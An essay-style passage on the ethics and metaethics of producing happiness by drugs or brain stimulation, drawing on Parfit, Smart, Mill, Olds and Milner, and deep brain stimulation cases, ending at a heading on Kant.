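# Whether it is wrong to drug people into happiness, and whether moral claims can be more than preferences

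## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers who write about happiness often imagine a drug or device that produces it directly, and ask whether using it on someone would be wrong. In the plainest version, a doctor slips a drug into a man's coffee. The drug is safe, and a single dose leaves him content for the rest of his life. He was not ill or especially unhappy beforehand, nobody asked his permission, and he never finds out. A neighbour who hears the story thinks the doctor did something wrong.

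Many people would agree with the neighbour, but it is harder to say why the act is wrong, since the usual complaints about drugs (they ruin people's health, they wear off) don't apply here. The neighbour needs a reason that fits the case, and finding one is a matter for ethics, the study of which acts are wrong and why. A sceptic could still accept all her facts and reply that she has only told us what she prefers. That objection belongs to metaethics, the study of what people mean when they call an act wrong and whether anything makes such claims true.

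### A reaction and a principle

The neighbour might say "I would hate that" or "that is wrong". The first is a report about her, and someone who would love the drug can agree that the report is true without changing his mind about anything. The second looks like a claim about the doctor's act, and anyone who thinks the act was fine has to deny it. Some philosophers think the two sentences have far more in common than their grammar suggests. But the difference is enough to show that people need grounds for calling the act wrong, though not for hating the thought of the drug.

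A principled reason here is a general rule that yields the neighbour's verdict on the doctor and that she would also accept in other cases. "Never put contentment drugs in a man's coffee" only restates that verdict. "Never change someone's mood without asking" is too broad, since it would also make it wrong to put on a cheerful record when a gloomy friend visits. She can then narrow the rule, accept the odd result about the record, or give up her verdict on the doctor.

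In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), the blogger jefftk went through this exercise for wireheading, which means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly. At first, joy from a wire struck him as much less valuable than joy from music or company. Then he suspected that people discount pleasure from drugs only because drugs tend to do harm overall, a reason that wouldn't apply to a harmless technique. He tried out two rules. If happiness is all that matters, forcing the wire on people who hate the idea could turn out to be right, which he found repellent. If satisfying people's current preferences is what matters, the rule fails for a small child who insists on having a hot coal. It also fails for a fetus too young to have preferences, whose mother's heavy drinking will harm the child later. He finished unsure, inclined to think that the happiness rule comes closer, and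 ready to consider that his intuitions were wrong. A reaction that fits no acceptable rule may be a prejudice, or it may fit a rule nobody has found yet, and the strength of the reaction doesn't settle which.

### Three ways of being stronger than a preference

Someone who says that drugging the man is wrong, and not just unwelcome, could be thinking of the preferences of the man, of the neighbour who judges the act, or of the doctor who performs it. These are easy to confuse, so each needs its own label. The wrong is *independent of the person's wishes* if the act is wrong even when the man wants the drug or comes to want it. It is *independent of approval* if the act is wrong even when the neighbour, or everyone, approves. It is *binding whatever one's aims* if the doctor has reason not to perform the act even when nothing he cares about counts against it.

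A claim can have one of these kinds of strength and lack another. Suppose that calling an act wrong is just disapproving of it, and that the neighbour disapproves of happiness drugs even for people who beg for them. Her verdict is then independent of the man's wishes, since she would still disapprove however much he begged. But it still depends on her approval, because giving him the drug would no longer be wrong if she came to approve of it.

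Now suppose instead that it is a fact that nobody may alter another person's mind against his will. Drugging the man would then be wrong even if everyone approved of what the doctor did. Yet the wrong would still depend entirely on what the man wants, because the doctor would have done nothing wrong if the man had asked for the drug.

Independence of approval is the hardest of the three terms to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates it with a diamond. The diamond consists of carbon whatever we think about it, and we could all be wrong about that. Its price of $1000 does depend on what we think, because if we all thought the diamond was worth more, it would be worth more. A moral claim that is independent of approval is like the claim about carbon. Wrongness can still depend on minds, since the pain an act causes or the intention behind it can clearly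 make it wrong, but it can't depend on the attitude of whoever is judging the act. Independence also doesn't imply that anyone knows the moral facts, because people can be mistaken about facts that hold whatever they think.

The difference between an act's being wrong and the doctor's having a reason not to do it is clearest in the case of manners. The British philosopher Philippa Foot began her 1972 paper *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* with advice that depends on what the hearer wants. If you tell a traveller that he should take a certain train home, then learn he is going somewhere else, you have to take it back. But a rule of etiquette, such as the rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, applies just as much to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not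 take it back on hearing that the member is resigning the next day. Yet a man who ignores etiquette may be right that he has no reason to follow it.

Foot argued that morality was in the same position. The man who rejects it because he sees no reason to obey its rules, she wrote, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". On this view, the doctor's act could be wrong, and its wrongness as independent of approval as the carbon in the diamond, even if he had no reason to hold back. Foot later rejected the comparison with etiquette, according to Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021). Even if she was wrong about morality in 1972, the etiquette example is useful because it separates whether a rule applies to a person from whether it gives him a reason to act, a distinction that the word "should" obscures.

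### Preferences, actual and improved

"Preference" also needs a more precise definition. Philosophers commonly use it for a subjective comparison: a particular person ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes this from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another. Here, the things ranked are states of affairs, and the person need never learn which of them came about. If the man prefers a life in which nobody doses his coffee, the doctor has frustrated that preference, even though the man notices nothing and feels fine.

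Some preferences rest on mistakes. A man might refuse a happiness drug only because he wrongly believes that it destroys the liver. An idealised preference is what someone would prefer if he were better informed and reasoning well. Richard Arneson's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, is fairly demanding. It requires thorough deliberation with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. But there seems to be no easy way to work out from a person's actual preferences what he would prefer under those conditions. So a doctor can always claim that the man would have agreed if he had thought it through, and it is not obvious how anyone would check.

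People also have preferences about their preferences. In a 1971 passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, Harry Frankfurt called these second-order desires, and he thought that only humans could form them. The standard example is an addict who wants his drug but wishes he didn't. Likewise, a man might prefer not to be the sort of person a pill could satisfy, but a sufficiently thorough pill could remove that second-order preference too.

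### Whether the drug was good for him

The doctor's obvious defence is that he did the man good. Whether he did depends on what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, which philosophers call well-being. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted theories of well-being into three kinds. This classification is now standard, but it has critics. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one.

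Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a person's life go better or worse for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Jeremy Bentham's simple version holds that the value of an experience depends mainly on its intensity and duration. On this view, the man is better off if the drug brings him more pleasure over the years than he would have had without it. The secrecy does not make him worse off, because it does not change how anything feels.

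Even a hedonist has to decide what pleasure is, though. Parfit denied that quenching a thirst, solving a puzzle and knowing that one's child is happy share any distinctive feeling. He thought they were all pleasures because the person wants each experience while having it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria. According to the view Parfit called preference-hedonism, torment with a clear head was the better state of mind for Freud. A preference-hedonist will favour the drug only if the man would prefer the state it produces, as an experience, to the states it replaces. The best-known objection to both versions of hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies whatever experiences one likes.

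Desire theory is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied. On this view, the secrecy can matter. If someone badly wants not to be deceived and others deceive him, he is worse off even if he never finds out. But the theory is too broad if it counts every preference. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting him to recover, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger is cured, Parfit's desire is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life go better. So he restricted the theory to preferences about one's own life.

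Parfit used an imaginary drug to show another difficulty with adding up satisfied desires. After one injection, you have an extremely strong desire for another every morning. Supplies are ample, and neither the desire nor its satisfaction is pleasant or painful, provided that you get the dose within the hour. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the injection would do you a great deal of good. Parfit found this implausible. He preferred to count only global preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, as a whole. Few people would have a global preference for an addict's life.

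For the man with the coffee, then, a desire theorist has to ask what he prefers about his life as a whole. His answer may have changed after the dose, and the theorist can't reach a verdict without deciding which answer counts, or how to weigh the two. Appealing to idealised preferences helps in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a young monk who began his training in childhood and turns down work as a cook or gardener outside the monastery because he has no idea what either would be like. Better information might change his mind, but it would make no difference to John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her, while others conclude that preferences, however well informed, are not what makes a life good.

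On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity and the development of one's abilities. The bad things include manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. On such a list the doctor has harmed the man in at least two respects, whatever the man thinks. His life may not be worse on balance, because a list theorist can also count contentment as a good, and the answer then depends on how much weight each item gets. Critics often call such theories elitist. Parfit suggested a compromise, on which what is good for someone is to have knowledge, love and the rest while strongly wanting them, and either without the other has little or no value. On this view, the value of the drugged man's contentment depends largely on what he is content with.

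Desire theorists and list theorists will often agree that deception was bad for the man but disagree about why. A desire theorist would say it was bad for him because he did not want it, while a list theorist would say that people do not want to be deceived because it is bad for them. The difference matters when the drug works on the aversion itself. If a dose left him with no objection to the deception at any time, the deception would not be bad for him on the desire theory, but on the list theory it would be as bad for him as before.

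This doesn't yet settle whether the doctor acted wrongly, because a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone can hold a very élitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalistic interference. Similarly, a hedonist could accept that the doctor made the man much better off and still think the doctor acted wrongly.

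### What the neighbour is doing when she calls it wrong

Metaethicists disagree about what sort of claim the neighbour makes, and about whether it could be true.

Subjectivists hold that the attitudes of a person or group make moral claims true. In the simplest version, when the neighbour says "the doctor did wrong", she means "I disapprove of what the doctor did", and she is right as long as she disapproves.

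Expressivists hold that she is expressing her disapproval without describing anything, including herself. A. J. Ayer, an early proponent, compared "stealing money is wrong" to the exclamation "Stealing money!!", which shows disapproval by its tone but is neither true nor false.

Error theorists think that she does try to describe the act, but that nothing has the property of being wrong, and that all positive moral claims are therefore false. In *Error theory*, Richard Joyce compares this with the view that talk about God is meant to state truths but fails to, and he counts J. L. Mackie among error theorists.

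Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever follows from the standpoint of an agent who values or reasons. On this view, the neighbour is right if a case against the doctor follows from commitments that anyone deciding what to do must have. On more modest versions, the case must follow from the values that a particular person holds.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. If the neighbour's claim is one of them, it would still be true even if everyone, including the neighbour, came to see the doctor as a benefactor.

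Those who think moral sentences only express disapproval have to explain why "wrong" behaves like an ordinary descriptive word. It appears in questions, conditionals and the premises of arguments, as we would expect if moral sentences state facts. Realists have to explain how facts that don't depend on our attitudes could give us obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats attempts to say which side bears the burden of proof as slippery and indecisive.

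### The order of the cases

Each of the nine cases below removes one explanation of what is wrong with drugging or wiring people into happiness. The first is electrodes in the brain, where the simplest explanation is that the person is not really happy. In the second, the happiness is real but the person refuses it. In the third he is grateful afterwards, and in the fourth he chooses it himself, in Nozick's machine. In the fifth, a whole society has made its people content from birth, so they never had a contrary wish to override. Any wrong that remains must then be independent of the person's wishes. The sixth case, a pill that makes everyone approve, also removes the disapproval of onlookers. The seventh and eighth, two officials who disagree about drugging a water supply and a hedonist who believes that moral truth supports using the drug, test how much is gained by holding that wrongness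 does not depend on approval. The last case is a person who would drug others and does not care that it is wrong, which leaves only the question of whether a moral verdict can bind someone whatever his aims.

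## Electrodes in the brain: whether the stimulated person is happy

The neighbour may say that a man with a wire in his brain isn't really happy. If she is right, her objection needs no further explanation, because the wire doesn't produce the happiness its defenders promise. But she could mean either that he feels worse than he looks, which experiments might settle, or that feeling good in this way isn't happiness. Scientists have been putting electrodes into the brains of animals and people since the 1950s, so there is some evidence about how the stimulation feels.

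### Olds and Milner's rats

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, noticed the effect by accident. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024), he was using a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second shocks through an electrode in its brain while it was loose in an open arena. The rat kept going back to the place where it had last received a shock.

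In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, reported an experiment in which the rats could shock themselves. They put each rat in a box with a large lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, pressing the lever sent current into the rat's brain during a three-hour acquisition period and did nothing during a 30-minute extinction period. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. They considered the stimulation rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on than off, and punishing if it pressed less.

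Four of the rats had electrodes in the septal area, in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, report that these rats responded for 75% to 92% of the acquisition time but only 6% to 21% of the extinction time. The measure is coarse, since one press counts as half a minute of responding, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. Olds and Milner thought this reward might control an animal's behaviour more strongly than any other experimenters had used. At some other sites the animals did everything they could to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference.

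The experiment shows that rats will work for the current, but not how it feels to them. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* explains that psychologists at the time tended to equate reinforcement with reward and reward with pleasure. Olds titled a 1956 article "Pleasure centers in the brain".

### Heath's patients

People, unlike rats, can describe what they feel. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began stimulating the brains of patients with schizophrenia in the 1950s because he theorized that the illness was a disorder of emotion. The patients felt pleasure when he stimulated the septal area, according to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, but the treatment worked poorly. Infections, seizures and other complications were frequent at first, when his group had little experience of implanting electrodes.

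In an experiment published in 1963, Heath's group implanted electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain. They labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive", gave him a lever and a button to activate them, and kept changing which electrode each one controlled. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats this as an obvious case of mind control. Heath also tried to "eliminate" a patient's homosexuality by stimulating his reward system during heterosexual acts, which *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* describes as forced.

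Much of what Heath did was wrong regardless of what happiness is. He exposed sick people to serious risks for a treatment that did little for them, and he used the method to try to rid a man of desires that needed no cure. These are strong objections, but they would apply equally if the electrodes had produced no pleasure, so they don't show whether there is anything wrong in itself with pleasure produced by electrodes.

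### The patient who asked for a higher setting

In modern deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant thin electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery under the skin. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and more experimentally for psychiatric illness. "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 article by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a patient who had come to like the side effects. The science writer Lone Frank retells the case in "Can You Overdose on Happiness?", published in *Nautilus*.

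The patient, a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system. He came to a hospital in Tübingen because the battery powering them needed changing. Synofzik, the neurologist on the case, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him each time to rate his well-being and his anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt his well-being was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his well-being reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he found the feeling fantastic but a bit too much, and his anxiety rose back to 7. They agreed on 3 volts, which left him more or less normal on both counts.

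The next day he felt fine, but asked for a higher setting to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He told the patient that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that a person's mood needs room to move both ways so that he can experience good events as good. In the article, he and his colleagues added that doctors have no obligation to go beyond a therapeutic level because a patient wants it, just as they don't let patients calibrate their own pacemakers. Frank doubts the comparison, since few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on his own mood. The patient went home on 3 volts, came to his check-ups for a while, then disappeared.

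Synofzik and his colleagues did not think that raising someone's happiness in this way was necessarily unethical. They objected that nobody had shown that it benefits people, and that it was expensive, at about $20,000 for the device and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. Both objections concern the technique as it was in 2012. They would not apply to a cheap technique with good evidence of benefit, and neither implies that the man at 4 volts was not happy.

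Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses another patient, a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose device made her very happy without reducing her compulsions. She asked her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave the settings alone because she finally felt well. He switched the device off, telling her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy. Schermer thinks the decision was probably justified but finds his reason incomplete, since doctors also aim to improve their patients' quality of life and the goals of medicine can change.

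She puts more weight on the difference between feeling good and doing well. She considers the argument that true happiness is a reasonable response to one's circumstances, so it needs a reason and not merely a cause. The current caused the woman's good mood, but if her compulsions still kept her from working or seeing friends, nothing in her life gave her a reason for it. This argument is attractive, but it seems to rule out too many cases. People with cheerful temperaments often have no better reason for their good moods than the woman did, and hardly anyone denies that they are happy.

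Schermer herself prefers the philosopher L. W. Sumner's view that a person's well-being consists in her satisfaction with her life, provided that she is informed about it and judges it by her own values. A patient who knew that the device was causing her mood and that her compulsions were as bad as ever would probably conclude that her life had not improved. But if the alternative was to be both disabled and miserable, she might reasonably judge that her life went better with the stimulation on, and Schermer accepts that it would then be better for her. This view therefore gives no general reason to think that happiness from electrical stimulation is fake. Schermer also warns against too quickly calling such a mood a symptom of mania, because the label makes the mood easier to dismiss.

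Other patients also tend to enjoy these states while they last. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 people treated for the disorder. Seven described spells of unusually high spirits that lasted about two days after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of the seven wished the spells had lasted longer, though two found them a bit too much.

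But nobody has found a setting that reliably produces contentment. Discover's *Brain Stimulation's Complex Emotional Effects* describes a study by Scangos and colleagues, which found that current at a single site could be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the patient's mood. At one site it calmed the patient when she was alert, but worsened her mood and made her too drowsy when she was already sluggish. The largest trial of deep brain stimulation for depression found no benefit. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who helped introduce the treatment, told Frank that when it does work, its lasting effect has nothing to do with euphoria. In her view it removes something that was weighing on the patient. She was sceptical of colleagues who target the reward system instead, and predicted that their patients would want more and more current.

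### Wanting and liking

In a 1986 medical report, Frank found a patient who fits that prediction. A middle-aged American woman had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and a control that let her stimulate herself. The current turned out to have an erotic effect. She turned it up almost to full power and pressed the button for whole days at a time, even though the stimulation disturbed her heart rhythm several times. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected to wash, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

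She said the stimulation felt good. But her pressing alone would not have shown this, because people can want something intensely without enjoying it much. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the motivation to get a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking", and argues that they depend on different systems in the brain.

To test this, researchers need a measure of liking that doesn't depend on how hard an animal tries to get something. They drip a solution directly into its mouth, so it doesn't have to approach the food or even choose to swallow it, and watch its face. *Ventral pallidal regulation of motivated behaviors and reinforcement* explains that rats stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and that other mammals react in much the same way. Researchers measure wanting separately, by how much the animal eats or how hard it will work for food.

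The two measures can change independently. Destroying the dopamine system that runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, or blocking its receptors, changes how much an animal voluntarily eats. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the animal's facial reactions to taste may not change at all. Wanting can also increase by itself. When drugs release another region, the ventral pallidum, from inhibition, animals eat and gnaw compulsively whether or not they are hungry.

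Liking seems to depend on much less of the brain than wanting does. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge traces it to a few small "hotspots" that can amplify the pleasure of a taste, and describes the circuit as fragile compared with the large dopamine system behind wanting. He suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. The distinction has held up in recent work on eating. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, uses it to explain why a cue can make people seek tasty food even when they don't enjoy it any more than before.

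This shows that we can't tell from the lever count whether Olds and Milner's rats felt anything pleasant. The facial test is indirect too, because a lick of the lips is a reaction to a taste, and concluding that the rat consciously enjoys it requires a further inference. Smiles are not much better evidence in people. Doctors sometimes look for a smile when they adjust a patient's device, but *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* cautions that the current can produce such signs directly, which makes the patient's mood harder to judge.

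In *Are wireheads happy?*, the blogger Yvain concluded that someone could find a black-market brain surgeon and end up desperate to keep the current running but not happy. He thought this was also a problem for anyone who infers what is good for people from their choices, because choices measure wanting, while a utilitarian who hopes to make people happy is trying to increase liking. A reader objected that the "utility" economists infer from choices was never meant to be the utility that moralists want to maximise, and Yvain agreed that he had confused the two. But his point still applies to a desire theorist who counts every craving as a preference. The woman with the sore finger was getting what she most strongly wanted, much like Parfit's addict with his daily injections.

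### Smart's electrode operator

Suppose the wire does produce liking, and the person is also contented. The neighbour might still say that the person isn't happy. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart considered this reply in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), his book with Bernard Williams.

Smart, a utilitarian, was thinking about an old dispute between Bentham, a simple hedonist, and John Stuart Mill, who thought some pleasures higher than others. In ordinary life the two can usually agree about what to do. Poetry is better than a child's game like pushpin even on Bentham's terms, because its pleasures last and lead to others. Smart wanted a case in which that argument fails, and he found it in Olds and Milner's rats. He imagined a bald man of the future with several electrodes in his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, another for eating and another for drinking. This "electrode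 operator" does his full share of work at the office or factory, then goes home and uses the electrodes for a few hours, with no bad after-effects. Smart thought a pure hedonist would have to call a society of such people satisfactory, though his own first response was "Surely not".

Smart had no doubt that the operator would be contented and enjoying himself. He relied on the rats' lever-pressing as proof of pleasure, and on Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that to enjoy yourself is to do what you want to do and not want to do anything else. Berridge's work casts doubt on both. By Ryle's suggestion, a rat that presses the lever and ignores its food is enjoying itself whether or not it likes the current. But Smart can stipulate that his operator likes it, and his question about happiness then remains open.

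In answering, Smart recalled buying a ticket for a cable car, knowing that he would soon be dangling over a chasm and wishing he hadn't. He would still have been annoyed if they had refused to sell it to him. The electrode operator's case is the reverse, because we know that we would be perfectly contented once the current was on, but we are not contented now at the prospect. Smart thought that we hesitate over the word "happy" because being contented with a prospect and being contented when it arrives usually go together, and here they don't.

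He concluded that to call someone happy is partly to describe him and partly to express a favourable attitude. The person must at least be fairly contented and moderately enjoying himself for much of the time, so it would be absurd to call someone in constant pain happy. If A calls B happy, A must also be contented at the prospect of B being in that state of mind, and of being in it himself if he had the chance. Someone who dislikes the idea of life at the switch can therefore admit that the operator is enjoying himself but decline to call him happy, without making a mistake about him.

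One of Smart's own examples seems to raise a problem for his definition of "happy". He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that others exist and are in agony, and delights in the thought. Smart preferred this universe to an empty one, and the philosopher G. E. Moore would have disagreed. But Smart added that even Moore would grant that the deluded sadist was happy, and he concluded that the word is partly descriptive. The example seems to show more than that, because Moore would hardly have been pleased at the prospect of such a state of mind, so by Smart's definition he should not have called the sadist happy.

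Experiments can test whether people use the word "happy" in Smart's way. In *The Good in Happiness* (2014), Jonathan Phillips, Sven Nyholm and Shen-yi Liao found that people are less willing to call someone happy if they think her life is morally bad, even if she feels just as good. That supports Smart's general idea but not his exact definition, because thinking a life immoral is different from not wanting it for oneself. The effect might also be a bias in how people apply a purely descriptive word. Either way, someone who already disapproves of the wire is a poor judge of whether the man attached to it is happy.

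This result is awkward for a utilitarian like Smart. He denied that anyone could prove the principle of utility and held, roughly as an expressivist would, that a person's ultimate principles depend on his attitudes. Someone who says "you ought to maximise happiness" then expresses an attitude twice, once in "ought" and again in "happiness". Two utilitarians could accept this principle, agree on every fact about the operator's life, and still disagree about whether to hand out electrodes. Smart accepted this, calling it "simply an ultimate difference in attitude". He didn't think it mattered much in practice, because the higher pleasures had so many useful effects, but he conceded that this defence might fail "in a world made safe for electrode operators".

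The neighbour has a similar problem. If the man turns out to crave the current without enjoying it, then "he isn't really happy" states a fact and is a good reason to leave his brain alone. But if he enjoys it and is contented, and Smart is right about the word "happy", her remark mostly restates her dislike of the procedure. If she came to like the idea, she could start calling him happy even though nothing about him had changed. To show that her objection is more than dislike, she would have to defend a view like the one Schermer considers, that happiness needs a reason in the person's own life, and then explain why people who are cheerful by temperament can be happy without one.

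### What the drug in the later cases has to be like

No electrode so far has worked well enough to isolate the moral question, so the remaining cases have to stipulate a drug that works better. The drug must produce liking as well as wanting, and it must not leave the person craving more, as the button left the woman who pressed it. It must not cause anxiety, as stimulation at 5 volts did, or seizures or heart trouble. The person must also go on working and caring about his family, as Smart's operator does, because otherwise people could object to the neglect of his work and family.

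The single dose in the man's coffee can meet all of these conditions without surgery. We can leave open whether the result counts as happiness. If he is content, enjoys his life and comes to no medical harm, the neighbour can no longer object that the drug doesn't work.

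## The person who refuses: happiness by force

Some people may not want wireheading even if it works perfectly. jefftk imagined a future in which people routinely work and save for fifteen years, then pay to be wireheaded at thirty. A few holdouts prefer to stay as they are, and the government sets up a programme to wire them against their will. He thought this sounded like dystopian science fiction, but asked whether wiring the holdouts could be right, or even a duty.

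We can suppose that the holdouts know the relevant facts, including that the wire is safe and that their wired friends are contented, and still refuse.

### The hedonist's sum

Suppose one of the holdouts is a thirty-year-old woman with forty years to live, and we score her happiness out of 10 for each year. Without the wire she would average 5, for a total of 200. With it she would average 9, for a total of 360. The operation would frighten and anger her, so we subtract 20 points, as much as four years of her ordinary happiness. That leaves 340, which is 140 more than she would have had without the wire. A hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, has to conclude that the government should wire her.

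These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Her distress would have to subtract more than 160 points, or thirty-two years of ordinary happiness, to reverse it. If the wire sometimes fails and leaves people at 1 a year, each failure loses 180 points, but the programme still does more good than harm as long as it works on more than about 56% of people.

Other people's feelings could make a difference, as jefftk noticed. If a thousand onlookers are each upset enough to lose more than 0.14 of a point, their losses outweigh the woman's gain. But in his future nearly everyone already has a wire, so they would be hard to upset, and the government could also wire her quietly. In any case, it would be strange if upsetting other people were the only thing wrong with wiring her by force.

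A hedonistic utilitarian can also say that no government should have this power, because officials would make mistakes or use the wires for their own ends. That is an excellent reason not to trust any real government with it. But it implies that an honest and competent programme would be fine, and the woman objects to that too.

### Counting preferences instead

A preference utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences, weighted by strength. The woman ranks forty years at 5 without the wire above forty years at 9 with it. Her ranking already takes the extra happiness into account, so the government can't say she overlooked it. According to jefftk, the two kinds of utilitarian usually give the same advice. For example, he prefers chocolate to candy because he thinks it would make him happier. They disagree here because he also dislikes being forced to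 do things, even when he agrees they would make him happier.

Liberty Fund (2024) suggests that preferences can help utilitarians with another hard case, where someone crosses a coma patient's boundaries without doing any harm. A hedonistic utilitarian can recommend supervising such patients or locking their doors, but can't easily say what was wrong with the act. A preference utilitarian can say that it went against what the patient wanted, even if the patient never finds out. The same answer would also apply to the man with the coffee.

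But it can't be right to obey every wish someone has at the moment. In jefftk's example, a small child sitting in front of a fire points at a hot coal and says "Want! Want!" The child's preference is as strong as any adult's, but nobody should hand over the coal.

One way to deal with this is to count idealised preferences. The child wouldn't want the coal if he understood what it would do to his hand, whereas the woman already understands what the wire will do. A defender of the programme might reply that she is missing something too, because she has never been wired. She could try it for a day, but that might change what she wants as well as what she knows, which is the difficulty in the next case. Another way is to count the preferences the child will have later, when his hand hurts. But then the woman's later preferences would also count, and jefftk pointed out that once she has the wire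 she may want very strongly to keep it. He therefore limited the view to current preferences, which brings back the problem of the coal.

The example supports the programme less than it first seems to. An adult who keeps the coal out of reach doesn't change the child, who can still be upset about it, whereas the programme changes the woman herself. Someone can accept that we should sometimes stop people from hurting themselves without accepting that we may alter them to make them happier.

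Under preference utilitarianism, the woman's protection also depends on what other people want. Suppose her refusal has a weight of 100, but a thousand wired neighbours find the holdouts gloomy company and would mildly prefer them to be wired too, with a weight of 0.2 each. The neighbours' preferences add up to 200, so the theory implies that the government should wire her. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people should have or do "external", and argued that utilitarians should leave them out of the sum. Leaving them out gives the answer most people want, but a utilitarian needs a reason to do so. The natural reason is that the neighbours have no say in what happens inside her head, however many of them there are.

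### Consent and rights over the body

That reason is a principle about rights. No one may do anything to a competent adult's body without her consent, whatever good would come of it. In a well-known statement of this principle from 1914, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". The doctor with the coffee also violates this right, because although the man drank willingly, he had not agreed to take the drug.

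The principle has familiar exceptions. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim, and parents decide for small children. Many people would also let the authorities confine someone with a dangerous infection to protect others. None of these exceptions applies to the woman, who is conscious, adult and no danger to anyone.

The scope of the right is less clear. An electrode in the brain intrudes on the body, but the government might find a way to lift her mood with a signal from a distant mast. If the signal would wrong her too, the right has to cover her mind as well as her body. It then needs some limit, because people constantly affect each other's moods without asking.

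Hedonists have long been skeptical of rights of this kind. Bentham called natural rights "nonsense upon stilts". He thought that only law creates real rights, and he judged laws by their effects on happiness. A hedonist can ask what the woman's right is for. If it is there to protect her interests, it fails in this case, because respecting it leaves her 140 points worse off. If it isn't, Liberty Fund notes that a utilitarian may say its value looks mysterious.

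The woman can answer that the right protects her authority to decide, even against her own interests. This would explain why the same operation is acceptable when a volunteer asks for it, and why pointing to large totals doesn't help. People who believe in rights often accept that enough good to others can justify infringing a right, for example by shoving somebody aside to save a crowd. But the programme's benefits go to the people whose rights it infringes. If there are a million holdouts, the government can offer them 140 million points in total, but each has already turned down her share. This seems a good answer, though a hedonist who cares only about how lives feel has no reason to accept it.

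### Mill's argument against paternalism

John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion without relying on rights. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may compel someone only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Under Mill's principle, the woman's friends could reason with her, plead with her and tell her she is a fool, but neither they nor the government could force her.

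Mill made an exception for children and others who still need care. He also excluded societies he considered backward, which few of his admirers would now defend. His best-known exception concerns a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. This is close to the case of the coal, but it doesn't cover the government, which has had time to tell the woman what she is missing.

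But Mill was a utilitarian, and said he would not rely on any idea of right independent of utility. Much of his case depends on the claim that people know their own feelings and circumstances better than anyone else, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. A hedonist can accept this about marriage or religion but deny it about the wire, because by the time the government approaches the last holdouts, it has years of evidence that people who get the wire are happier for it.

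Mill also argued that people develop by making their own choices, and that individuality is part of well-being. This argument applies to the woman however good the government's evidence is, but a strict hedonist cannot use it. If choosing for herself matters only because it leads to pleasure, then the wire is better for her because it gives her more pleasure. If it matters for some other reason, then pleasant experience is not all that makes her life go well. Mill's principle can forbid the programme outright only if he gives up simple hedonism, as critics have often accused him of doing.

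### Kant's formula of humanity

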